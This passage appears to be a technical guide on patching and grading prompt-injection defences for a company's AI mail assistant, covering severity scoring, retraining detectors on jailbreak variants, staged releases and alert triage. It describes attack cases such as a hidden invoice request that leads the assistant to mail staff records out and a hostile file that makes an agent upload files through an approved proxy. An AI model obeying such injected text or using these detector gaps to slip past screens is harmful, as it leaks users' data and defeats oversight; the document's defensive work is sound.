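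Next, the maintainers estimate how general the hole is. They write 20 versions of the request in different words, put it in 20 other places, such as attachments and web pages, and write 20 versions that ask for other data or actions. The screen misses 13, 12 and 15 of these respectively, or 40 out of 60. The misses include more than close copies of the original, for which a narrow rule might have been enough. They suggest that the detectors rarely flag polite requests in plain view. Przymus and colleagues' bug reports exposed much the same weakness in other detectors.

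A company that skips this step may have to fix the same flaw twice. Microsoft's second round of fixes to Copilot may be an example, although Gruss didn't explain what the additional problems were.

### Rating the hole

The usual scale for rating software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a non-profit organisation of incident-response teams. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do anything and how much confidential data the attacker could read, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 10. Intigriti runs a platform through which companies pay researchers to report flaws. Its *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS still suits many security flaws in AI systems but that safety problems need an assessment specific to the customer.

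Assessors can disagree even when they use the same questions. Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, a score of 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (High), according to the record reproduced by GCVE (2025). Both used CVSS 3.1 and agreed that a stranger could read confidential data over the network without an account or any action by a user. Only Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

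Microsoft (2023) introduced a separate classification for AI systems so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss a flaw's impact in the same terms. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or use that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and as Important if the attack needs one or more clicks from the user. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft assesses the problem separately as a content issue. An injection that removes a customer's complaint from a morning summary would probably count as a content issue and get no security rating, even though the company could lose the customer as a result.

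OWASP has a scale for AI agents called AIVSS, which starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Its formula is

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × S/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score and S is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The first two values are close because most attacks on agents are written in plain language, so an attacker can reuse a published demonstration with little effort. M is 1 if the system has weak or no safeguards against the flaw, 0.83 if it has partial ones and 0.67 if it has strong ones.

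For the mail assistant, the ten factors might be as follows.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends mail without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and write, but only in office programs |
| Natural-language control | 1 | Requests in English lead directly to actions |
| Use of context | 0.5 | It acts on mail and documents, but on few other signals |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its actions vary from run to run, within some limits |
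| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show its actions but only part of its reasoning |
| Lasting memory | 1 | It stores notes between sessions |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Work with other agents | 0.5 | It uses one helper |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own tools or settings |
| Total | 5.5 | |

To rate the hole in invoice 4471, the maintainers must decide whether the employee's request to process the invoices counts as user interaction. The attack depends on that request, but the employee does nothing unusual and has no reason to suspect anything. The decision changes the rating under both schemes.

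| Does the request count as interaction? | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS | Microsoft's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7.1 | 8.6, High | Important |
| No | 8.7 | 9.4, Critical | Critical |

The maintainers should choose the second row. The question about interaction is meant to establish whether the attack requires a user to make a mistake, and this one only requires the employee to use the assistant as intended.

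OWASP advises comparing its scores by severity band, not by decimal places, and warns against averaging them. A flaw that scores 9.7 isn't meaningfully worse than one that scores 9.4. Another weakness is that the formula multiplies the score by 0.67 when strong safeguards are in place, so no flaw behind them can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP calls that multiplier provisional.

The formula can also help maintainers decide what to repair. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals over a long conversation. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or memory, because patching the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

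In the invoice example, the company should still consider restricting the agent's powers, not just repairing the flaw, even though those powers add only 0.7 points to a CVSS score of 8.7. The CVSS score is high because the attacker gets the staff records, which is possible only because the agent can search for them and send mail to strangers.

These scales rate a flaw that may last for months. Alerts about individual events need a different scale.

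### Choosing the layer

The obvious response to a missed attack is to make the detectors catch it, but many holes have a better repair elsewhere.

| What the maintainers find | Where to fix it |
|---|---|
| The text reached the model by a path that nobody had connected to the screen | In the application, by adding a checkpoint |
| The screen and the assistant extracted different text from the file | In the normaliser |
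| A detector missed text that looks clearly different from ordinary mail | In the detector or its threshold |
| Ordinary mail often contains the same kind of text, but the resulting action is unusual | In the agent's permissions or a check on its actions |
| The damage happens before the model reads anything | In the software's start-up sequence or configuration |
| Data leaves through a service that the company has approved | In the network proxy |

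Anthropic's three reports about Claude Code describe damage that happens before the model reads anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a stranger's project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file contains a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could answer. The other two cases worked similarly. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

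A screen in front of the model couldn't have stopped the command, because the command didn't pass through the model. Anthropic could have added a detector for settings files, but legitimate projects use hooks too, so the detector would have had to classify hooks as legitimate or malicious, with some risk of error. Anthropic instead changed the order of two steps, which made this classification unnecessary.

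The Cowork flaw let a hostile file make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The hostile file contained a key to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was Anthropic's own server, an approved service. The isolation around the agent worked as designed but did not prevent the upload.

Anthropic had treated its list of approved addresses as a list of places the agent could contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, including uploads to other people's accounts. The repaired proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and accepts only requests with the token Anthropic issued for that session. It runs inside the agent's virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

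A better detector might have caught the instructions in that file, but the proxy rejects the attacker's key however the instructions are worded. Such controls can still contain mistakes. Anthropic found that the first proxy, which it had written itself, failed, while the well-tested isolation software it used held up. A company that builds its own control should therefore have someone attack it before relying on it.

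Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It told Goldman that it was adding more layers of defence but didn't specify which layer it had changed. Gruss argues that a lasting repair would require models or applications to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Until then, he expects companies to rely on controls added case by case.

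For the mail assistant, the maintainers could lower the first stage's threshold. In the earlier example, moving from the medium to the low threshold caught seven more attacks a day but added about 40,000 false flags. The invoice might not be among those seven, because its text looks like ordinary mail. The assistant's action is unusual, though, because it sends staff records to an address the employee never mentioned.

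The maintainers therefore add a recipient check, like the one in *SPILLWAY*, to the tool that sends mail. Before a message leaves the company, ordinary code compares the address with the employee's request and the company's contact list. If the address appears in neither, the tool blocks the message. This protects the records even when the attack has worked on the model. The check doesn't stop false answers or attacks that send data to a known contact, so the maintainers also save the 40 missed variants for retraining the classifier.

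### Temporary rules for unrepaired flaws

The developers need three weeks to build the recipient check. In the meantime, the company can use a virtual patch, a temporary rule like those that operators of web application firewalls use while programmers fix a site's code. Under the definition in OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet*, a virtual patch also reports attempts to exploit the flaw. Makers of intrusion prevention systems, which block hostile network traffic, coined the term, according to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*.

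The maintainers write a rule that quarantines any outside email containing both a common term for staff records and a request to send something to an email address. It flags 40 emails a day, nearly all harmless, which take about 80 minutes to review. An attacker who asks for customer contracts would get past the rule, so the company also makes the assistant ask an employee before it sends anything to a new outside address. This interrupts more people, but it covers requests that the rule doesn't match.

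A company can add such a rule quickly only if it has prepared. SecurityInfoWatch lists OWASP's steps as preparation, identification, analysis, patch creation, testing and follow-up, and warns against installing a firewall in the middle of an attack. For the mail assistant, preparation means the maintainers can change a rule without rebuilding the assistant and know who has to approve the change, even at night.

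Once the rule is blocking the known attack, the repair seems less urgent and is easy to neglect. The company therefore gives the rule an owner and an expiry date four weeks away. If the developers haven't finished the repair by then, the owner has to renew the rule and explain the delay.

When the recipient check is ready, the maintainers turn off both temporary measures on the test copy and rerun the original invoice and all 60 variants. If no data reaches an unknown address, they delete the rule and stop the extra questions. The detectors still miss visible, polite requests, so that weakness stays on the task list.

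## Building, testing and releasing a patch

The recipient check doesn't cover every use of a polite, visible request, so the maintainers want to patch the first-stage classifier as well. They can start from the 60 variants of the request in invoice 4471, 40 of which got past the screen.

A patch of this kind goes through the following steps.

1. Write a stopgap rule against the observed attack.
2. Generate variants of the attack, and harmless items that resemble it.
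3. Retrain the detector on both, along with its older training data.
4. Reset the threshold, because the new version's scores aren't comparable with the old ones.
5. Test the new version on old attacks and on ordinary traffic.
6. Release it to a small share of the traffic and watch the results.
7. Keep the previous version ready, and go back to it if the new one causes trouble.
8. Retire rules that no longer catch anything the detector misses.

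The company took the first step when it introduced the temporary rule about staff records.

### One example, a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a handful of examples, retrain a detector on machine-written variants to block the whole family. They suggested this as an alternative to published defences meant to resist every attack, some of which had been broken within hours.

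In their test, Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The attacks came from six families of jailbreak. One family puts the harmful request into a code, and another leads up to it over several messages. Real attackers change a technique when it stops working, so the researchers also prepared an altered version of each family, such as the same trick with a different code. The defender saw only a few successful attacks, none of them altered. A language model then summarised how each example worked and wrote 1,000 new prompts per family that used the same technique to ask for other things.

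The researchers compared five ways of using this material.

| Method | What the defender does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Has a language model write a search pattern for each attack, and blocks any prompt that matches one | Very good on the same attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuning | Continues the guard's training on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on both |
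| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trains a simple classifier on the lists | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Holds up better on altered attacks |
| Added reminder | Appends text to the user's prompt that reminds the protected model of its principles | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gains little from more variants |

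With one example from each attack family, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on altered ones.

The regular expressions, also based on one example, cut success on the same attacks more than 15-fold. Attacks in one family often share phrases or a layout, so a pattern that matches one tends to match others. But a regular expression matches characters, so it fails when the attacker uses different ones, such as by writing the text in another code. The mail assistant's temporary rule has the same weakness. A classifier fine-tuned on many differently worded variants may learn what they have in common, which is more likely to stay the same when the wording changes.

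Peng and colleagues' method for generating regular expressions is still useful for writing stopgap rules. They gave the language model up to five attempts at each pattern. After a failed attempt, they showed it the attack the pattern had missed or the harmless prompt the pattern had wrongly matched, and the model tried again.

Much of the gain from fine-tuning came from the variants. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded after the patch, counting both the original attacks and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per family, about 1.3% did. The researchers kept the amount of training equal by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered attack success by about another 40%, though it didn't fall steadily with each stronger model.

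Many of the variants were poor. One turned a dangerous request into a question about building a device to warn a community in an emergency. Training the guard to treat that question as an attack would teach it to block similar harmless questions. The mail assistant's maintainers should therefore check that each variant is still a request for something the assistant shouldn't do. They can run each one on the test copy, or have a second model judge them and read a sample of the variants themselves.

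All five methods increased refusals on harmless prompts from WildChat, by amounts that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable, and fine-tuning increased them least. The researchers had reset the fine-tuned guard's threshold so that, on the training data, it refused as often as it did before fine-tuning. Without this step, a guard can appear to improve merely by blocking more of everything. The test may still make fine-tuning look better than it is, because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat and Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on such prompts before. A general-purpose guard would have to screen less familiar traffic, but the mail assistant's company only has to screen its own mail, so it can train on the same kind of traffic.

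### Rapid Response in production

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes Rapid Response among the measures that protect its models against weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its Constitutional Classifiers. It split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on variants of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because a company can only train on attacks that have already happened. But the later attackers were not facing the patched classifier, so the figure doesn't show how well it would resist people trying to get around it.

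Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production sometimes took days. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days to adjust a classifier and weeks or months for an attack that requires a new kind of defence. A company that wants to patch faster should therefore look first at its release process.

When Anthropic switched these protections on, it said it expected people to find new jailbreaks. It estimated that a highly effective public one would be available on at most one day in five to ten. Anthropic considers this tolerable because it expects that someone developing such a weapon would need help over weeks or months. The thief behind invoice 4471, however, needs only one email to work. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that rapid patching is a good defence when each failure does little harm, but may be inadequate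 when a single failure does a lot. The mail assistant's company can't rely on patching to protect its staff records, so the recipient check came first.

The Chinese technology company Sangfor has automated more of the work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates its guardrail, a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and other software checks the samples, retrains the classifier and decides whether it is good enough. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the samples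 are weak in such languages, and staff took over.

These systems deal mainly with hostile users. Google's email and document assistant has the same problem as the mail assistant. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps its defences up to date. The company collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to an owner in a central catalogue.

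A program called Simula then generates variants. Google retrains its classifiers on some of these and tests them on others. It also uses the new examples to revise the prompts of its language-model detectors and to train Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions. Because this takes time, Google also has a central store of fixed rules, such as which tools the assistant may use in succession. Staff can change these rules through a configuration update, and can add a regular expression against an urgent threat without waiting for a retrained model.

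Google measures the effect of a change by simulating the same attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with the defence switched on and then off. The comparison shows whether fewer attacks succeed, which the detector's recall alone doesn't. Gavish says that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but gives no success rates. The only figure in the post, a 75% boost to the generation of synthetic data, doesn't measure security. The post is therefore good evidence of how a large company organises patching but weak evidence of how well the patching works.

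### Harmless look-alikes

When Anthropic retrained its classifier on jailbreak variants, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Nearly all the new hostile examples were presumably about biology or chemistry, so the classifier could reduce its training errors partly by flagging advanced biology. Anthropic thinks adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably correct this.

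Ming and colleagues include such examples in every round. If an attack puts familiar requests into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese, they put harmless requests into the same form so that the guard learns that the form isn't dangerous in itself. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, every harmless sample is also about that subject, including some that discourage gambling. If the harmless samples were unrelated, the guard could get every answer right just by recognising the topic, and it would then block legitimate questions about it.

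The balance between hostile and harmless samples also matters. Sangfor's original guard caught only 43% of hostile gambling requests, so it mostly needed more hostile examples. It caught 97% of jailbreaks based on role-play but flagged 67% of harmless role-play, so there it needed harmless examples. The researchers run each new sample through the current guard eight times. They keep every sample with a wrong or uncertain result in any run, and only some of the rest. For gambling, this left 2,740 of the 4,000 samples, and the retrained guard caught 98.9% of hostile requests with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 96.9% and 2.0% after training on all 4,000. For role-play, the smaller set did about as well as the full one, so the more dependable benefit is a smaller training set.

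For the mail assistant, the look-alikes are genuine requests for staff data from payroll firms, pension providers and insurers. The maintainers collect 300 from old mail, have a language model write more, and check them as carefully as the hostile variants.

### Resetting the threshold

Retraining changes all of a classifier's scores. If the old version flagged 1% of harmless emails at a threshold of 0.8, the new one might flag 0.3% or 4% at the same threshold. The maintainers therefore score a fresh sample of harmless emails with the new version and set the threshold so that it flags only 1% of them.

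The sample has to be large. With 20,000 emails, the maintainers expect 200 above the threshold, but chance could make this about 28 higher or lower. The true false-positive rate could therefore be from about 0.86% to 1.14%, which means up to 1,400 more or fewer flags a day.

A company can accept a higher false-positive rate, blocking more harmless items to be more confident that the classifier catches the hostile ones. Anthropic calls this widening the "safety margin". It did this with the classifiers that guard its Claude Fable 5 model against misuse for hacking, and acknowledges that they block some ordinary security work as a result. The mail assistant's maintainers could do the same for a week while they retrain, but they should record it as a separate decision so that nobody mistakes the extra catches for the effect of the patch.

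### Tests before release

Sangfor's system applies a numerical rule to each retrained guard. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The system releases a guard if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the guard scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. If it scores between 90 and 95, or has lost more than 5 points on an earlier threat, the system trains it again, penalising missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. If the guard fails a second time, the system refers the case to a person.

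The limit on losses matters because a classifier can get worse at old attacks while it learns a new one. Sangfor compares each version only with the one before it, so a guard could lose 5 points several times in a row and still pass every time. This didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report, where the score on the first threat stayed between 95.2 and 96.7. A company can prevent this kind of gradual decline by comparing each new version with the best earlier result.

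F1 is less suitable for the mail assistant because precision depends on how common attacks are. The gambling guard scored 98.6 on its test set, but a false-positive rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 false flags a day in the company's mail. The maintainers therefore set separate limits for recall and false positives before running the tests. They train on variants generated from the rewordings and new placements of the invoice request, and hold out the 20 versions that ask for other data or actions. Suppose they get these results.

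| Test | Limit for release | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variants kept out of training | At least 15 flagged | 5 | 16 |
| 400 attacks from earlier holes | At least 367 flagged | 372 | 369 |
| 20,000 harmless emails | At most 1.1% flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless emails from each group of senders | At most 3% flagged in any group | 2.1% | 6.4% |

The patch fails the last test. The group with the 6.4% rate is the payroll and pension providers, whose requests look most like the attack. They send so little of the company's mail that the overall rate hardly changed. The maintainers add 500 more look-alikes from this group and retrain. The group's rate falls to 2.4%, and the new version flags 15 of the 20 variants, just enough to pass.

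Twenty variants are too few to measure recall precisely. Catching 16 of them would be compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 56% and 94%. The result also becomes less trustworthy each time the maintainers retrain and test again, because they are choosing the version that happens to do well on those 20. After a few rounds, they need new variants.

Finally, they follow Google's practice and run the 20 variants against the test copy of the assistant, first with the old classifier and then with the new one. They run each variant 20 times with each classifier, or 400 runs per classifier.

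### Detectors that get worse with time

A classifier also needs retraining when nobody has reported a hole, because attackers' habits change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

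The researchers then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week's version labelled the new prompts, and they trained the next version on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised average recall from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining with correct labels. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version to recognise nearly all of the following week's attacks.

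It worked less well when the detector started with only one week of labelled data. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, recall was then 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% when the labels were correct. The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the data that the detector classified with the least confidence. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall dropped from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of the detector that they never retrained. Ming and colleagues similarly lost 8 to 9 points of F1 when they trained only on the samples that were hard for their guard, so a classifier apparently needs the easy cases too.

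The speed of the drift is uncertain. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 techniques on a website where users voted for their favourites. The researchers used the votes to simulate how often people would have used each technique. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers who study a screen would probably make it obsolete sooner.

The mail assistant's company can't copy the self-labelling because attacks are too rare in its mail. In Piet and colleagues' data, about one prompt in six was a jailbreak. A detector with 99.7% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would label about 3,888 jailbreaks and 20 harmless prompts as hostile, so 99.5% of its hostile labels would be correct. In the company's mail, where one item in 10,000 is hostile, the same detector would label about 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless emails as hostile in every million emails.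 Nine in ten of those labels would be wrong, and the next version would be trained on them. The company should take its hostile examples from reports and from reviewers' decisions on quarantined mail.

Unflagged mail is safer to reuse, since only 14 or 15 of almost a million items a day are missed attacks. But these are the attacks the screen needs to learn to catch, and each one enters the training data labelled "harmless". So when the maintainers find a hole, they have to search the stored training mail for similar requests and correct the labels before they retrain.

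Retraining a detector on recent attacks doesn't prepare it for a wholly new technique. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that weren't in their data. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second method, based on a prompt's effects instead of its wording, caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that has already produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the method treats the rest of the prompt as a jailbreak.

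The method is too slow to run on everything, and it detects an attack only after the attack has succeeded. The researchers propose using it to find new threats for analysts to examine. The mail assistant's maintainers could similarly examine emails that preceded an unusual action. They would replay each email on the test copy with different requests from the employee and check whether the assistant keeps doing something the employee didn't ask for.

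### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also exploit the patching process. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that someone who gets a few doctored attacks into the retraining data can make the new classifier block harmless items or miss hostile ones.

The mail assistant's maintainers can reduce this risk with several checks.

- A person confirms each reported attack before anyone generates variants from it. Ming and colleagues keep this step manual partly to make poisoning harder.
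- No single report or sender supplies more than a small part of the new training data.
- Each training sample carries a record of the report it came from, so the maintainers can remove everything derived from a bad one.
- The main test set contains only items that the maintainers have chosen and labelled themselves.
- The maintainers measure false positives separately for each topic, file format and company name that matters to the business. An average over all mail could hide a classifier that blocks every message about one supplier. They compare recall across the same groups.

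If a group has fewer than about 300 harmless emails, that is too few to show a false-positive rate below 1%, so a person has to look at what the new version flags.

### One release decision

While the maintainers retrain the classifier, a colleague proposes a broader fixed rule. It would quarantine any outside email that asks for internal records, not only staff records. In a trial on stored mail, the rule wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless items.

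Even that small share comes to about 500 false flags a day. All the classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues' final system together refused the same share of real traffic, and this rule would be one of many. At two minutes each, reviewing the flags would take nearly 17 hours a day, the work of two more people. The maintainers could send the flagged emails to the language-model judge first, but the judge missed the visible version of the invoice request, so it would probably clear the attacks along with the harmless mail.

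To measure the rule's benefit, reviewers check everything it flagged in one day's mail and find two attacks that the screen had missed. By the harm figures used earlier, withholding a harmless email does 1 unit of harm, and an attack on an assistant with full permissions does 2,000. The rule would then prevent 4,000 units of harm a day and cause 500, so the company should release it.

By now, however, the recipient check is working. Suppose it lowers the average harm of a missed attack to 50 units, the figure used earlier for an assistant with reduced permissions. The rule then prevents only 100 units of harm a day while still causing 500, so the maintainers reject it. Two attacks in one day is a small count, so the true daily average could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 7. Even at 7, the rule would prevent only 350 units.

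The same rule would have been worth releasing three weeks earlier. When maintainers estimate a patch's value, they have to count the harm an attack could still do despite all the other defences, and that harm can change whenever one of those defences changes.

### Releasing in stages

The retrained classifier has passed its tests, but tests on stored mail can't cover everything that will happen in use. For the first few days, both versions score all incoming mail, but only the old version filters it. The maintainers then read a sample of the items on which the two disagree. Running both versions takes more computing time, but the new one can't hold up anyone's mail.

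Next, the new version replaces the old one for 5% of employees. The maintainers choose people rather than individual emails, so that each employee has a consistent experience and can report what has changed. They include some staff from accounts and personnel, who get the requests that the patch affects most. The group receives about 50,000 items a day. The new version's first stage should flag about 500 of them, which is enough for the maintainers to notice a rise in false flags within hours.

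The same group receives only about five attacks a day, so the maintainers can't tell from a stage of a week or two whether recall has improved. They have to measure that on the stored attacks. During the stage, they can watch for damage to ordinary work: more items in quarantine, more tasks that the assistant abandons, slower checks, more items marked "not checked" and more complaints. They should keep the stage running over the end of a month, when most invoices arrive. If nothing goes wrong, they extend the release to 25% of employees and then to everyone.

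Until then, the old classifier screens data for 95% of employees, so any stopgap against the hole has to stay on for all of them until the release is complete.

If the company stores each email's verdict on arrival, an email that arrived before the release will still have its old verdict when the assistant opens it a month later. The log should therefore record which version of the screen produced each verdict, and the software should check the email again if that version is out of date.

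### Going back

The maintainers save each version of the screen as a complete set: the normaliser, the rules, the classifier, the thresholds and the judge's prompt. If they restored the old classifier but kept the new threshold, they would get a combination nobody had tested.

Sangfor's training method makes a bad round easier to undo. Ming and colleagues train every version from the same base model on all the data collected so far, rather than continuing from the previous version. If a round goes wrong, they can discard it and nothing from it carries over into later versions. The drawback is that the training set grows each time, which is one reason they keep only part of each batch.

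The maintainers decide in advance when to roll back a patch, because people tend to defend a patch they have just spent a week on. In the 5% stage, they expect about 21 first-stage flags an hour. Twice as many would be very unlikely by chance, so the software could restore the old version automatically at 42 flags an hour. A company-wide newsletter might trigger an unnecessary rollback, but that does little harm during a trial.

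Rolling back to the old version reopens the hole that the patch closed. The maintainers may have to switch a stopgap back on at the same time, so they keep it ready until the new version has run for everyone for some weeks. They also use the old version to rescreen mail that the faulty version quarantined, and release the harmless items without waiting for a reviewer.

### Retiring old rules

Companies add stopgap rules in a hurry and rarely remove them. If the mail assistant's screen accumulated 20 rules that each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of harmless mail, together they would produce about 10,000 false flags a day, as many as the whole first stage produces now. Old rules also make the screen harder to change, because people forget why the rules were added and don't know what would happen if they were removed.

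Every three months, the maintainers switch off each rule, one at a time, on the test copy and check whether the rest of the screen catches the attacks that the rule was meant to stop. They also search the log for hostile items that only this rule flagged. If the rest of the screen catches the old attacks and the log has no such items from the past three months, they remove the rule. They keep any rule that still catches something and assign it a new owner if the old one has left.

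The attacks stay in the test set after the rule is removed, because a later version of the classifier may stop catching them. The maintainers would then need to put the rule back.

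## Grading alerts by severity and by user preference

Patching improves the screen, but the screen still raises flags. The mail assistant's two detection stages flag about 286 items a day, and about 86 of them are attacks. Reading an item in quarantine takes about two minutes, but handling it as an alert takes about five, because an analyst also has to check what the assistant did and record a decision. Handling every flag as an alert would take about 24 hours of work a day, or three people's full working days. The company therefore has to settle most flags without a person, and it needs a grade to identify the ones a person should handle.

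### Three meanings of "High"

An alert marked "High" may mean that the detector is nearly certain, that the content itself is very harmful, or that the agent could do great damage by obeying it. An item can score high on one of these and low on the others. An email that threatens an employee with violence is harmful, but it contains no instructions for the agent. A polite request for customer contracts contains nothing offensive, yet the company could lose clients if the agent complied.

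The operator of a public chatbot worries about what users will get the model to write, so the harm in the content matters a great deal. The mail assistant's security grade depends mostly on the detector's confidence and the possible damage. *Rule Severity*, a guide from the email-security vendor Sublime Security, combines the two by defining severity as "confidence-weighted impact", which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do.

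In the earlier example, an attack did 2,000 units of harm if the assistant had all its tools and 50 if it could only give a false answer. Suppose an attack does 500 units of harm if the assistant can also change files or save notes. Suppose also that when both stages flag an item and the suspicious passage is hidden, the item is an attack 95% of the time.

| Detectors' result | Agent can only answer the employee | Agent can also change files or save notes | Agent can also send data out or read sensitive records |
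|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage clears the item: 0.045% chance of an attack | 0.02, log only | 0.2, log only | 0.9, log only |
| Both stages flag it: 30% | 15, Low | 150, Medium | 600, High |
| Both flag it, and the passage is hidden: 95% | 48, Low | 475, Medium | 1,900, High |

The company only logs anything below 1 unit. It grades anything from there up to 100 as Low, up to 500 as Medium and above that as High. The last two rows have the same grades. Once both detectors have flagged an item, the chance of an attack is already 30%, so it can rise by a factor of only about three, while the possible damage varies by a factor of 40. At this stage, an analyst learns more from a list of the assistant's tools than from a more precise detector score.

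The grade should also depend on what has already happened. If the screen withheld the item before the model read it, the grade drops by one step. If the assistant has carried out any part of the request, the alert becomes Critical.

| Item | Confidence that it is an attack | Harm in the content | Damage if the assistant obeys | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security newsletter that quotes an attack, which an employee wants summarised | Low, since the second stage cleared it | None | A wrong summary | Log only |
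| A customer's email that threatens an employee | Low, since it asks the assistant for nothing | High | None | No security alert, but the personnel department needs to see it |
| A review on a supplier's page that tells AI assistants to recommend the product | Medium | None | A biased answer | Low if the model read it, otherwise log only |
| An email with a hidden request to forward customer contracts | High | None | Loss of the contracts | Medium if withheld, High if the model read it, Critical if the assistant sent anything |

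Multiplying the two quantities can give the same score to alerts that need different responses. A 30% chance of a false answer and a 0.75% chance of a stolen contract both come to 15 units. For the first, it may be enough to mark the gap in the answer, while the second deserves another check. Secureworks' *Detection Severity and Confidence* describes a product that shows severity and confidence as separate scores. Google Threat Intelligence's *DTM Alert Severity Definitions and Examples* describes one that first uses confidence to remove obvious noise, because too many false alarms tire analysts, and then sorts the remaining alerts by severity. The mail assistant's company can order the queue by the multiplied score and show both figures in each alert.

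Sublime Security warns that its standard grades won't suit every organisation, because each has different controls behind the detector. The mail assistant's company should therefore recalculate its grades whenever it adds or removes a control such as the recipient check.

### What the product scales measure

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's service for detecting harmful text and images, grades how harmful the content is. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* defines four levels (safe, low, medium and high) for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For example, fiction that depicts violence without glorifying it is rated low, and praise of terrorism is rated high. The service's jailbreak classifier returns only yes or no, according to a post on a Microsoft community site. A hidden request to forward contracts would presumably be rated safe in all four categories, however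 much damage it could do.

An administrator also chooses the severity level at which the service starts to flag content. According to Microsoft's page, the Low threshold flags everything of low severity or above, while High flags only the most severe content. The page also calls Low the "least restrictive setting" and High the most restrictive, which is backwards.

The classifiers in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails rate their confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The administrator sets the filter strength. Low strength blocks only text rated high, while High strength also blocks text rated medium or low.

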